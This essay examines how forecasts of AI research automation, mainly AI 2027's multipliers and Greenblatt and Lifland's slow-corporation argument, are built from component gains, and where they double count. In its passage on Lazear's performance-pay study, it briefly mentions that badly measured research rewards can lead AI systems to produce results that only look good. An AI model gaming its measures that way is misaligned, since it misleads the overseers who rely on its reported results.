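The different lengths of time represent differences in speed. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which everyone works 50 times as fast. The number of chips varies so that all three companies have the same total compute. The comparison is not meant to include side effects of this arrangement, such as AutomatedCorp's apparent ability to let a training run go on for five years.

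If NormalCorp needs at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match SlowCorp, the step between them is worth at least 10x. Greenblatt and Lifland infer that the step to AutomatedCorp should also be worth at least roughly 10x. Their best guess is around 20x, which they don't derive from anything more specific.

AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's workforce, while NormalCorp has 5 times SlowCorp's. The ratios differ deliberately to allow for the parallelisation penalty. With exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, 5 times the staff and 50 times the staff both raise the pace by a little over 3x. Leaving quality aside, each step then increases effective labour by a similar amount, about 150 to 160 times.

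Whether they produce equal progress depends on how well labour can replace compute. The table puts both steps into the production function from the previous section, with equal weights for labour and compute.

| ρ | SlowCorp to NormalCorp | NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 12x | 13x |
| −0.2 | 23x | 6.8x |
| −1 | 78x | 2.0x |

In the Cobb-Douglas case the argument works almost perfectly. At ρ = −1, someone can consistently believe that SlowCorp would make almost no progress and that AutomatedCorp would be only twice as fast as NormalCorp. The more a shortage of labour slows SlowCorp in these examples, the less AutomatedCorp gains.

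Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this possibility using the example of a wheat farm, which suffers badly with a hundredth of its usual water but gains little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research works this way. Research compute grew more than ten million times in the 12 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition system that helped start the current wave of AI. They argue that progress should have suffered if labour and compute were useful only within a narrow range of proportions. They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people and have only median researchers. Those aliens could make the same argument about a company like NormalCorp, and they would be wrong to assume that faster workers would hardly help them. Anyone who thinks that gains run out at exactly the human level therefore needs a specific reason.

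Other differences between the two steps could also matter. People lose time getting started and switching between tasks, which is a bigger problem when they have only a week, so part of SlowCorp's handicap may be peculiar to human work. Researcher quality also changes differently. SlowCorp loses its best researchers while its median stays the same, whereas AutomatedCorp's median rises greatly and its best people are about as good as before. If a lab depends mostly on a few outstanding people, losing them slows it more than gaining thousands of equally good researchers speeds it up.

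One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argued that the scarce input is large experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, and that the number of these didn't grow ten-million-fold after AlexNet. Researchers could hardly have invented reasoning models, for instance, by experimenting on GPT-2, a far weaker language model from 2019. A reply suggested that AutomatedCorp could optimise smaller models and run many experiments close to their full size. It would give up perhaps a factor of 1,000 in training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a much faster lab could make up. This works only if the smaller models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them.

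Another reader calculated that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and asked what anyone could do with them. Labs have built their methods around today's ratio of people to chips. If they had always had SlowCorp's ratio, they would have designed training runs that finish in a day and automated far more of their testing. Much of the damage to SlowCorp would therefore come from the sudden change, and the step up to AutomatedCorp brings no matching gain. This objection weakens the 10x considerably, because readers base their intuitions about SlowCorp on labs as they are now. The reader who raised it admitted having no clear intuition about how a lab adapted to scarce labour would perform.

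Another comment pictured automation differently, as more people with longer to think between experiments. The gain depends on how much the extra thought improves the next experiment, and the commenter tentatively expected this benefit to shrink quickly. Someone else worried that 1,000 groups might reach the same 20 insights 50 times over, and considered 10x more likely than 20x. A reply said that even at λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers gives about a 5x gain in speed, and that these workers are also 50 times faster.

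The thought experiment is most useful for exposing inconsistent beliefs. Anyone who expects little from AutomatedCorp needs to explain why the present amount of labour is special. A shortage of informative experiments would explain this, but intuitions about SlowCorp can't show whether labs will face that shortage.

### Work without breaks and instant hiring

Davidson's 3x assumes that people work 8 hours a day. For a 40-hour week, the factor would be 168/40 = 4.2x. A forecaster has to check whether the speed estimate already includes this factor.

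Greenblatt and Lifland's 50x speed figure already includes a factor of 3 for working day and night, according to a footnote. It also includes time saved through better coordination and by handing easy tasks to weaker models. Without the factor of 3, the speed is about 17x, which still includes these savings. Multiplying the 50x by another 3 for working day and night would count that factor twice and give 150x.

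Davidson can list the 3x separately because his 1,000x refers to subjective time, the time that passes from the AI system's point of view. A subjective year without sleep or leisure contains about three human working years, so the system does 3,000 years of human work in a calendar year. This 3,000x pace is 30 times the 100x that 1,000 people would achieve, and 30 is the product of his 10x and 3x. In general, a speed measured per calendar day already includes work done at night, unlike a speed measured per hour of work.

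The gain from AI researchers working nights and weekends also depends on what the lab is waiting for. Training runs already continue overnight, so an AI researcher working at 3 a.m. can't make a healthy run finish sooner, but it can stop a failed run or start the next one at once.

Instant hiring mainly affects how soon a lab gets its parallel labour. Davidson assumes that even after investors recognise the importance of AI, human input to software research will grow by only about 25% a year, because finding and training good people takes time. At that rate a 50-fold increase takes roughly 16 years. Copying AI workers removes this delay. But once a forecaster has counted 50 times the workers, quick hiring only brings that gain forward, so it isn't another factor to multiply by.

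Unlike a new hire, a copy of a trained worker needs no introduction to the project, which supports a milder parallelisation penalty. It can also start with a colleague's full knowledge of the work in progress. Davidson mentions that AI workers spend less of their existence in education and retirement, but this is a gain only for a whole economy, because a company's headcount already excludes students and pensioners.

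### When does more skill stop helping?

Davidson gets his 100x for skill by comparing average world income, about $10,000 a year, with the more than $1 million that the most productive people can earn. Income is a poor measure of skill here, because workers in poor countries often earn little due to their tools and institutions, and top earners may owe much of their pay to the size of the market. Davidson doesn't apply the 100x to research, since researchers are already near the top of the world's range. AI 2027 instead uses a survey about differences within AI research.

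Jones's formula, which gave only 1.7x for machines ten times as productive, also shows how much the value of skill depends on how many tasks remain for people. In the table, as in his example, machines start with half of all research tasks and a third of research spending, and ρ is −1. Each row gives the share of today's human tasks that AI takes over, and each column gives machine productivity relative to now.

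| Human tasks taken over | Same productivity | 10x productivity | Unlimited productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 1.7x | 2.25x |
| 25% | 1.2x | 2.5x | 4x |
| 50% | 1.4x | 4.1x | 9x |
| 90% | 2.0x | 14x | 225x |
| All | 2.25x | 22.5x | No limit |

In the top row, raising AI productivity soon adds little. Doubling it makes research 23% faster, but going from 100 times today's level to infinity adds only about 10%, because the tasks people still do limit the pace. In the bottom row, a tenfold increase in AI productivity always makes research ten times faster. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the effect of higher productivity without first deciding how much of the work AI can do.

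Jones concludes from this that AI must take over about half of all human research tasks before any level of ability can make research ten times as fast. If AI takes over 60% of them, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as today, and at 80%, about 10 times. He applies this to a scenario from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, in which a data centre holds millions of AI geniuses that work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, even these geniuses wouldn't make research ten times as fast.

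Jones expects that gains could be very large in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but modest in drug development or particle physics. He also warns that AI handles only some of the tasks that research machines do. If AI improves half of those tasks without limit, while equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators stays the same, the 2.25x in the top row falls to 1.44x.

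AI research is hard to place on this scale. Its human tasks are almost all cognitive, which puts it near the bottom of the table, but its experiments need chips, which don't improve just because the researchers do. With ρ at −1, a fixed number of chips and a weight of one-third for compute, perfect researchers who did nothing to improve the experiments would make research only 3 times as fast. Better research taste can raise the speed-up above 3, but only until a lab chooses and interprets its experiments about as well as anyone could. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that such a limit must exist, but see no particular reason to think that labs are close to it.

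Jones's framework also affects how forecasters should interpret AI benchmarks. A benchmark usually reports the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, so a success on one question makes up for a failure on another. That suits an exam, but when designing a rocket, one wrong calculation can make the whole design fail, so an average score exaggerates how useful the model would be. Jones suggests building benchmarks from the full list of tasks behind a real research result, then varying the effort on individual tasks to measure how strongly the result depends on each.

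### Motivation and the allocation of talent

We can compare Davidson's 2x for motivation with a well-known study of human workers. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) examined Safelite, an American company that installs car windscreens. In the mid-1990s, Safelite switched from paying installers by the hour to paying them for each windscreen, and output per worker rose by 44%. Lazear could follow individual workers through the change, which let him separate two causes. About half of the gain came from the same people producing more. The rest came from changes in the workforce, mainly because the company could now attract more productive installers, and possibly because fewer of its best ones left.

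Only the first half, about 1.22x, is a gain in motivation. The change in the workforce supplies another 1.18x (1.22 × 1.18 ≈ 1.44). For AI, the change in the workforce corresponds to choosing a better model to copy, so it belongs under skill. If a forecaster has already assumed that every copy matches the best researcher, using the full 1.44x for motivation would count that choice twice. Replacing Davidson's 2x with 1.22x would lower his total for research from 60x (10 × 3 × 2) to about 37x.

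But Lazear's figure isn't a direct estimate for AI research. Windscreens are easy to count, so the company could reward exactly what it wanted. Research is harder to measure, and rewarding the wrong thing can encourage people or AI systems to produce results that only look good. The gain also depends on how much harder people could have been working beforehand. Installers on an hourly wage had little financial reason to hurry, while researchers at a leading AI company may already be working about as hard as they can.

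AI workers may not lose motivation as humans do, since they don't get tired or want to go home. This is a reason to expect steady effort, but it doesn't justify an extra factor if the speed estimate already includes it, as an estimate based on how quickly an AI system completes tasks does. The remaining advantage would be loyalty. Trammell notes that AI models presumably won't leave a lab to found competitors, and that some growth models imply a very large benefit from this. The lab would benefit over years by keeping knowledge that departing staff would have taken elsewhere, not by getting more work done per day.

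The best-known estimate for the allocation of talent covers the whole U.S. economy and comes from *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (2019), by Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 but 62% in 2010. Inborn talent for these professions is unlikely to have shifted between groups, so many women and Black men in 1960 must have been working in jobs that wasted their abilities. Using a model of how people choose occupations, the paper attributes 20% to 40% of the growth in market output per person over those 50 years to better allocation of talent.

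If output per person grew by about 2% a year, it rose 2.7-fold over the period, and better allocation contributed a factor of roughly 1.2x to 1.5x. The estimate depends on the model, because nobody can observe what the excluded people would have produced. It also describes the removal of barriers such as discrimination and unequal schooling across an entire country. A leading AI company probably has less misallocation to correct, because it already selects staff from a large pool and can move them between projects.

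The mechanism applies to AI labour even less well than the number does. Better allocation raises output because different people do best in different jobs. Identical copies of one model have identical talents, so a manager gains nothing by swapping two of them. The company does gain from being able to put its best worker on every project at once, but an estimate that gives every worker top skill already includes this. Better allocation adds a separate gain only if the company runs several models with different strengths or gets better at deciding which projects deserve the most labour and chips.

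## How did AI 2027 turn component gains into multipliers of 5 and 25?

Kokotajlo and Lifland built the two main multipliers in the AI 2027 forecast from component gains like these. For the superhuman coder, they multiplied five factors, got 5.8x and settled on 5x. For the superhuman AI researcher, a similar list of factors gave 417x, which they didn't believe, so they based their forecast of 25x on two other calculations. Most of the inputs are guesses or answers from informal surveys of a few people, but the arithmetic is easy to repeat.

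### Five factors for the superhuman coder

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into two parts, selecting experiments (including interpreting the results) and implementing them (coding, running and monitoring). The superhuman coder takes over implementation, while leading human scientists still decide what to try. Because the AI coders have 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers, AI 2027 supposes that coding as a whole becomes about 100 times faster. Research speeds up much less, because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to do next.

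Faster coding may not lead to more experiments. AI 2027 describes a typical month in which one large training run uses most of the company's compute and several teams share the rest. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments. Since the chips are already busy, most of the gain has to come from using them better. The forecast includes four gains of this kind and one loss.

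*Flexible prioritisation* means concentrating chips on the most important project. Companies normally avoid this because the chips would sit idle while that team wrote code. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, raising a team's share from 20% of the chips to 100% makes its project only about 1.5 times as fast. With superhuman coders, the next experiment is ready soon after the last one ends, so five times the chips makes the project about 5 times as fast. Other projects have to pause, so research as a whole goes 1.5 to 3 times as fast only if the favoured project yields 1.5 to 3 times as much progress per chip as the company's usual mix of projects.

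The 5x in this example is optimistic. Five times the chips would make a project 1.5 times as fast if it spends about 42% of its time running experiments. If coding takes up the rest of the time and becomes instantaneous, adding the chips after that makes the project 5 times as fast. But if human discussion takes up a tenth of the original time, adding them makes it only about 2.8 times as fast.

*Smaller experiments* become more attractive once coding takes almost no time, because any saving in compute then speeds up research directly. The company can also shift effort to work that needs little compute, such as building elaborate scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks).

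*Less waste* comes from catching bugs and stopping experiments early. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies often run overnight with nobody watching.

*Fancier experiments* test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations, which takes more code than human engineers would have time to write.

*Lack of diversity* is the loss from shared blind spots. The copies can't get a different perspective from each other, although they can still ask the human staff.

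The table gives each factor's range and geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the low and high ends.

| Factor | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |

The midpoints multiply to the published result:

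2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8

The published 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x follows from treating each range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and assuming that the five factors vary independently. The calculation starts with the natural logarithm of each factor's high end divided by its midpoint. The square root of the sum of the squares of these five logarithms is 0.54, which corresponds to a factor of 1.71. Dividing and multiplying 5.8 by 1.71 gives 3.4 and 10.

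The assumption of independence makes this interval narrower. The total would be 1.9x if every factor were at its low end and 18x if every factor were at its high end. Under independence, both extremes are unlikely. But several of the gains depend on how inefficiently companies use their chips today, so a forecaster who overestimates one has probably overestimated others. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their actual uncertainty is larger than the interval.

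The forecasters had reasons to adjust the 5.8x both up and down, and they settled on 5x. Superhuman coders could build richer training environments, which would make models more capable without new scientific insight, and they would help somewhat with choosing experiments. Both effects would raise the multiplier. But there may be bottlenecks the forecasters don't know about, and the time people need for thinking and planning may limit progress sooner than expected. The same approach also gave an implausibly high result for the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters weighed these points by judgement and called the 5x "just a guess".

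A later model by the same group allows for a gain of this size. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said the model gives a speed-up of roughly 15x from unlimited coding labour if research taste stays fixed. He was quoting from memory, and the model also relies on the group's own estimates, so the figure is more a check on consistency than independent support.

The interval of 3.4x to 10x does not affect AI 2027's range of dates because the takeoff simulation uses a fixed multiplier at each milestone and varies only the time that people alone would need between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among the limitations of their forecast.

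### Method 1: a longer list of factors gives 417x

The superhuman AI researcher selects experiments and implements them. OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in AI 2027, has computing power equal to about 10 million H100s in 2027. The company could run 200,000 copies of the AI on 5% of that computing power, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider equivalent to 50,000 workers who complete tasks 30 times as fast as the best people.

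They first listed what this workforce would add to the gains from the superhuman coder.

| Further factor | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Experiment design, debugging and early stopping | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments, part II | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Even fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Blind spots from lack of diversity | 0.3 to 1 | 0.55 |
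| Better research taste through quantity | 2 to 8 | 4.00 |
| Better research taste through quality | 1.5 to 5 | 2.74 |

The seven midpoints multiply to about 74. Multiplying this by the coder's 5x gives about 370x, but the published result is 417x, with a 90% interval of 130x to 1,900x.

The most likely explanation is that the calculation used the coder's original estimate of 5.8x, with its uncertainty, rather than the final forecast of 5x. That would give about 430x, with an interval of roughly 110x to 1,700x. A fixed 5x would give an interval of only about 100x to 1,300x. Neither matches the published figures exactly, so some of the distributions in the simulation may also have had a different shape.

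Research taste accounts for much of the total. The two taste factors multiply to about 11, and without them the result would be about 34x. Several other factors have almost the same names as those for the coder, but the forecasters meant them as further gains on top of the coder's.

Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected the 417x because it "feels too high" and considered their two other methods more reliable. Their 25x implies that going from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher multiplies the pace by 5, whereas their list of factors implies a factor of 74. Their 5x for the coder still comes from the approach they rejected here.

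### Method 2: adding one change at a time gives 26x

The next calculation starts with today's researchers and changes them into superhuman AI researchers in four steps. It uses answers from three small surveys.

| Change considered | Respondents | Median effect on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the compute | 185 people in a Twitter poll | Between 1.2x and 2x |
| 10 times the compute | 6 AI safety researchers in a Slack poll | 1.18x |
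| A tenth of the compute | 6 AI safety researchers in a Slack poll | 0.6x |
| Everyone at the company as good as its best researcher, compared with everyone at the median | 8 current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 6.25x |
| Everyone with the best research taste at the company, compared with everyone at the median | 8 current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 3.25x |

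In the first step, digital copies that complete tasks 30 times as fast replace all the researchers. The chips stay the same, so each copy has a thirtieth as much compute for each task. If a researcher with a thirtieth of the compute works at 22% of the normal pace, the company makes progress 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 times as fast, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round to 7x.

The 22% comes from the Slack poll, after two changes. The poll's median was 0.6 for a tenth of the compute, which the forecasters lowered to 0.4 using their own judgement. They did so because the Slack respondents seemed to do work that needs less compute than the Twitter respondents' work. The Twitter respondents may in turn need less than researchers at leading AI companies. The Twitter respondents expected to gain more from extra compute, which supports a lower number, but nobody asked them about having less.

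The Slack poll also supports some reduction. One respondent gave two answers, 1x for theoretical research and 0.5x for empirical research, and the forecasters counted them as separate responses. Theoretical research matters little for a company that trains large models, and leaving out that answer lowers the median from 0.6 to 0.5.

The forecasters then extended the result from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. They assumed a constant elasticity, so that each tenfold cut in compute reduces the pace by the same proportion:

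0.4^(log 30 / log 10) = 0.4^1.477 ≈ 0.26

The footnote gives this formula but states the answer as 0.22, apparently by mistake. With 0.26, the speed-up from the first step is 7.7x instead of 6.6x. The higher figure equals 30^0.6, which is what a Cobb-Douglas function gives with weights of 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for compute.

The mistake affects the final result much less than the judgement does. Correcting the 22% to 26% raises the method's final result from 26x to about 28x. Using the polled 0.6 instead of 0.4 would raise it to about 52x, because the first step would then give 14x. At 0.5, the first step would give 11x and the final result would be about 39x.

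A constant elasticity may also be the wrong assumption. The Slack respondents expected little benefit from ten times the compute but a large loss from a tenth of it, which suggests that compute matters more as it becomes scarcer. Fitting the CES function to their two median answers gives a ρ of about −0.6. The first step is then worth about 11x, compared with 14x at a constant elasticity. There are too few answers to establish ρ, but they suggest that the extrapolation understates the loss from cutting compute to a thirtieth.

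After making this estimate, the forecasters remembered that AI workers don't need to rest, which arguably makes them 60 or 100 times as fast as top humans instead of 30. Lifland thought this should raise the 7x to about 10x and the final result to about 37x. Kokotajlo wanted to keep 7x, the figure they published, because he considered longer hours less valuable than faster thinking and was reluctant to use answers about a tenfold cut in compute to predict the effect of a hundredfold one.

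The second step, parallel labour, increases the number of workers 30-fold, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate gives a 3x multiplier, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6x. They got this number by brainstorming about what the extra workers could do while experiment compute remains scarce. The workers could put 30 times as much thought into designing each experiment, debate the results as they come in, and stop a run as soon as another would be more useful. They could also pursue research that needs few expensive experiments, such as theory, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and evaluation design.

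A gain of 3x from 30 times the workers corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. Part of the loss comes from the fixed supply of chips, so the parallelisation penalty is less severe than that exponent suggests. If labour has a weight of 0.6, as in the first step, the 3x implies a λ of about 0.54, which is a milder penalty than the λ of 0.4 from the slow-corporation discussion.

**Skill.** The third step raises every worker to the level of the company's best researcher. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the forecasters asked eight friends with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25x, while the forecasters had guessed 4x beforehand.

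A real company already has some people above the median, so it would gain less than 6.25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it would gain half as much on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5x. Their 90% interval is 1.25x to 5x. They didn't get the one-half assumption from the survey. If a company's few best researchers already produce most of its progress, it could have less left to gain.

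**Diversity.** The last step accounts for the loss of variety when copies of one model replace a staff of different people. The forecasters "wildly guess" a factor between 0.28 and 0.95, although their summary table gives the low end as 0.25. The table's range has a midpoint of 0.49, so the full calculation is

7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 26.

AI 2027 gives a 90% interval of 8x to 139x. Treating the ranges as lognormal and the 7x as fixed reproduces the low end, but gives a high end of only about 85x. The published simulation must therefore have included more upward uncertainty than the listed ranges do.

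### Method 3: a direct question gives 24x

The remaining calculation starts from Forethought's interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who imagined 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. For the shortest period each considered, their answers imply that overall AI progress would be 1.5, 3, 3.3, 10 and 20 times as fast. The geometric mean is about 5x, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put a 90% interval of 1.25x to 20x around it.

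They double the 5x to convert overall progress into software progress, because software accounts for about half of AI progress. Then they multiply by the same 2.5x for skill as before, since the interviewees imagined copies of ordinary employees as well as the best ones:

5 × 2 × 2.5 = 25

The published median is 24x, with a 90% interval of 5x to 112x. The small difference from 25x probably comes from random variation in the simulation.

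Doubling slightly overstates software progress. As in the earlier example of weighted growth rates, a 5x speed-up in overall progress requires software to improve only 9 times as fast, rather than 10, which lowers the result to 22.5x. The error is larger for cautious answers. A 1.5x overall speed-up corresponds to 2x for software, but doubling gives 3x.

Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't adjust for work without rest here because, they say, the interviewers asked people to take it into account. The published interview script specifies 30 times the speed and 30 times the number of workers but doesn't mention rest. If the interviewees didn't consider it, Lifland's argument for raising the 7x applies to their answers too.

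### How much does the agreement between 26x and 24x show?

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast 25x because the two methods they considered more reliable had "surprisingly converged". But both results include the same skill factor of 2.5x, taken from one survey of eight people. If the survey result had matched the forecasters' initial guess of 4x, the skill factor would have been 2x, and both results would have been lower, at about 21x and 19x, but would have agreed just as well.

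Without the shared factor, the step-by-step method gives 7 × 3 × 0.49 ≈ 10, and the interview method gives 5 × 2 = 10. The results agree partly because the methods treat diversity differently. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, which would preserve the company's current variety of people. Replacing all employees with copies of an AI as good as the best researcher would lose that variety, but only the step-by-step method lowers its estimate to account for the loss.

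| Treatment of diversity | Step-by-step method | Interview method |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 26x | 24x |
| Loss included in both | 26x | 12x |
| Loss left out of both | 52x | 24x |

When both methods are given the same treatment, their estimates differ by a factor of about 2. That is fairly close given such wide intervals, and it doesn't make 25x unreasonable. But it makes the near-identical results look more like a coincidence than a sign of precision.

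The people who supplied the data also had similar backgrounds. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends. Forethought found interviewees through its professional networks and thought they best represented researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Forethought's report thanks Lifland for feedback, so he had probably seen its results before the AI 2027 forecast appeared. Seeing them could have influenced which guesses seemed reasonable in the step-by-step method, even if nobody tried to make the numbers match.

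### From 25x to 250x and 2,000x

For AI that surpasses the best human researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from the differences between human researchers. Their next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, has the same 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers as the superhuman AI researcher, so the multiplier increases only because of greater skill. By definition, its skill is twice as far above that of the company's best researcher as the best researcher's is above the median, on a logarithmic scale.

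The eight survey respondents had estimated that going from median to best research taste throughout a company would make research 3.25 times as fast. The forecasters used this number instead of 6.25x because they expected engineering to matter much less once AI had automated it. Two steps of 3.25x give 3.25² ≈ 10.6, which they rounded to 10:

25 × 10 = 250

Squaring makes the result sensitive to the survey. If the respondents had said 2x, the multiplier would have been 100x, and using the 6.25x for overall skill would have made it nearly 1,000x.

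The calculation also assumes that better taste keeps helping as much above the human range as within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this assumption on the grounds that they see no sharp drop in the value of taste among the best people. They guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. They argue that it would be a coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the best person measured so far. They also suggest, though they call this highly speculative, that the best possible human might be about as far above today's top researchers as those researchers are above their ordinary colleagues, and that AI could go further still. The argument is a reason to expect some room above the human range, but it doesn't establish that the next two steps are each worth 3.25x.

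The last milestone, artificial superintelligence, is far better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecasters put it about 1.25 steps above the superintelligent AI researcher, where one step is the distance between that system and the superhuman AI researcher. A little less than one step comes from comparing the AI with the best people in the whole field instead of one company, and about half a step comes from including all cognitive work instead of only AI research. One step had multiplied progress by 10, so 1.25 steps would multiply it by 10^1.25 ≈ 18 and raise the total from 250x to about 4,400x. The forecasters expected diminishing returns, so they reduced the 18x to 8x by judgement, which gives 250 × 8 = 2,000x.

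In AI 2027's scenario, the multiplier rises further, to 1,000,000x by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland put little effort into this number because they thought the story would be basically the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000x.

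## How does double counting arise, and how can it be detected?

Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected their 417x estimate because it felt too high. A likely cause of the high figure is double counting, which means including the same gain, or relief of the same constraint, in more than one component. Double counting can happen in four ways.

### Four ways to count a gain twice

Double counting can arise when a forecaster lists one mechanism under two names. When Forethought asked AI researchers how much they would gain if experiments never had bugs, the researchers stressed that the answer depends on what counts as a bug. A broad definition includes experiments based on a misunderstanding of the problem, which the researcher recognises only after seeing the results. Better experiment design prevents the same mistake. If such experiments take up half of a lab's compute, avoiding them doubles the number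 of useful experiments. But a forecaster who enters 2x under "no bugs" and another 2x under "better design" multiplies them to get 4x.

Two separate mechanisms can also relieve the same constraint. Smaller experiments, less waste and early stopping all save experiment compute. Multiplying their effects can still be correct. If every experiment shrinks to half its size, and the third of runs that used to fail now succeed, the same chips can run 2 × 1.5 = 3 times as many useful experiments. But the staff may have time to interpret only twice as many results. Research then goes at most twice as fast, and the remaining compute savings don't help until interpretation speeds up too. Multiplying also overstates the gain if two changes save the same chip-hours, for example when one prevents a failed run that the other would have stopped early.

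Gains also depend on the baseline. An AI system that stops hopeless overnight runs could save a lot today, but much less if smaller experiments have already cut a typical run from eight hours to ten minutes. In the AI Futures Project's model, further improvements in coding matter less and less as experiment compute runs short. Forethought describes a larger case, in which ASARA makes software improve 30 times as fast as today but earlier AI systems may already have achieved 10x. ASARA's arrival then only triples the pace, and multiplying 10 by 30 to get 300x would count the earlier gain twice. A changed baseline can also increase a gain. For example, faster coding makes flexible prioritisation more valuable.

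Double counting can arise when a forecast adds a separate factor for a gain that a milestone's definition already includes. As one of AI 2027's forecasters explained in the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the superhuman AI researcher milestone covers everything that researchers and engineers at these companies do to improve AI's research abilities. That includes data cleaning and managing training runs, so a separate factor for speeding up either would count the same gain twice. A factor for recruiting better staff, like the half of Lazear's productivity gain that came from selection rather than effort, would also be double counting, because the definition already fixes every worker's skill.

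### Do AI 2027's two lists overlap?

AI 2027's list for the superhuman AI researcher repeats much of its list for the superhuman coder. Both include flexible prioritisation, smaller experiments, fancier experiments and lack of diversity. Less waste, which for the coder consists largely of debugging experiments and stopping them early, appears in the researcher's list as "experiment design, debugging and early stopping".

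Kokotajlo and Lifland intended the later entries as gains "above and beyond" what superhuman coders would accomplish, and gave some of them names like "part II" and "even fancier". This defence against the charge of double counting is plausible for smaller experiments. The coders can quickly build a small version of an experiment, but people still have to judge which ideas a small test can settle. Superhuman AI researchers would take over that judgement. One of Forethought's interviewees expected AI to have better information than people, and perhaps better-calibrated intuitions, about what to try at large scale.

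The defence is weaker for flexible prioritisation, which has the same range in both lists. Multiplying the two entries gives about 4.5x at their midpoints and 9x at the top of their ranges. In the forecasters' example, giving the favoured project all the chips makes it at most 5 times as fast, so a 9x gain for the whole company is impossible in this example. A 4.5x gain would require that project to already supply 4.5/5 = 90% of the company's progress. AI researchers might think of a better project to favour, but that gain belongs under research taste, which has its own entries.

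The definitions of both milestones already require enough diversity of expertise to match several top people with complementary skills. Counting the loss from lack of diversity again makes the total too low, if anything. A further penalty should cover only what the definitions leave out, such as blind spots that all the copies share.

The total depends heavily on how one reads the five repeated entries.

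| Meaning of the repeated entries | Multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Further gains on top of the coder's | About 430x (published as 417x) |
| New values that replace the coder's | 74x |
| The coder's gains again, with nothing added | 64x |

Either lower reading removes most of the 417x. But even 64x is more than twice the 25x the forecasters chose, so overlap between the lists can't explain the whole gap. The two factors for research taste, which together contribute 11x, may be too high. They may also overlap with other entries, since choosing which project should get all the chips also requires taste.

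### Why did the same interviews give both 5x and 14x?

Forethought's interviews provide a rare test for double counting, because the same people estimated both the total gain and its parts. In March 2024, the five researchers interviewed considered the scenario behind AI 2027's third method. In the scenario, each employee has 30 copies, which all work 30 times as fast as the original and can do anything a person can do with a computer and the internet. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and additional chips run the copies.

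The interviewers first asked how quickly the copies would finish a past project that had taken at least a month, what would hold them up, and whether they could do it better. Next they asked how long the copies would need to make the AI progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years. They then went through possible sources of improvement that the interviewee hadn't already raised: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments, and better allocation of chips and staff. They also asked which kinds of work could bring large gains without running into a bottleneck.

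The table gives the answers as speed-ups. For overall progress, it uses the shortest period each person considered.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x | 1.5x to 2x | Less than for bugs | More than for bugs | About the same as for bugs |
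| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly far more | 20x | 2x to 5x | 2x to 4x | 10x | 10x to 100x |
| 4 | 10x | 10x | 2x to 5x | 2x to 5x | "Massively" faster | Little effect |
| 5 | No estimate | 3x | 1.05x | 1.1x to 1.15x | 1.15x to 1.2x | 1.05x |

The direct answers for overall progress have a geometric mean of about 5x, which AI 2027 used. Kokotajlo and Lifland got 14x when they combined each person's separate answers. Forethought's later paper doubles both numbers to convert them into software progress, giving 10x and 28x. A forecast based on these interviews could therefore change almost threefold depending on which answers it uses.

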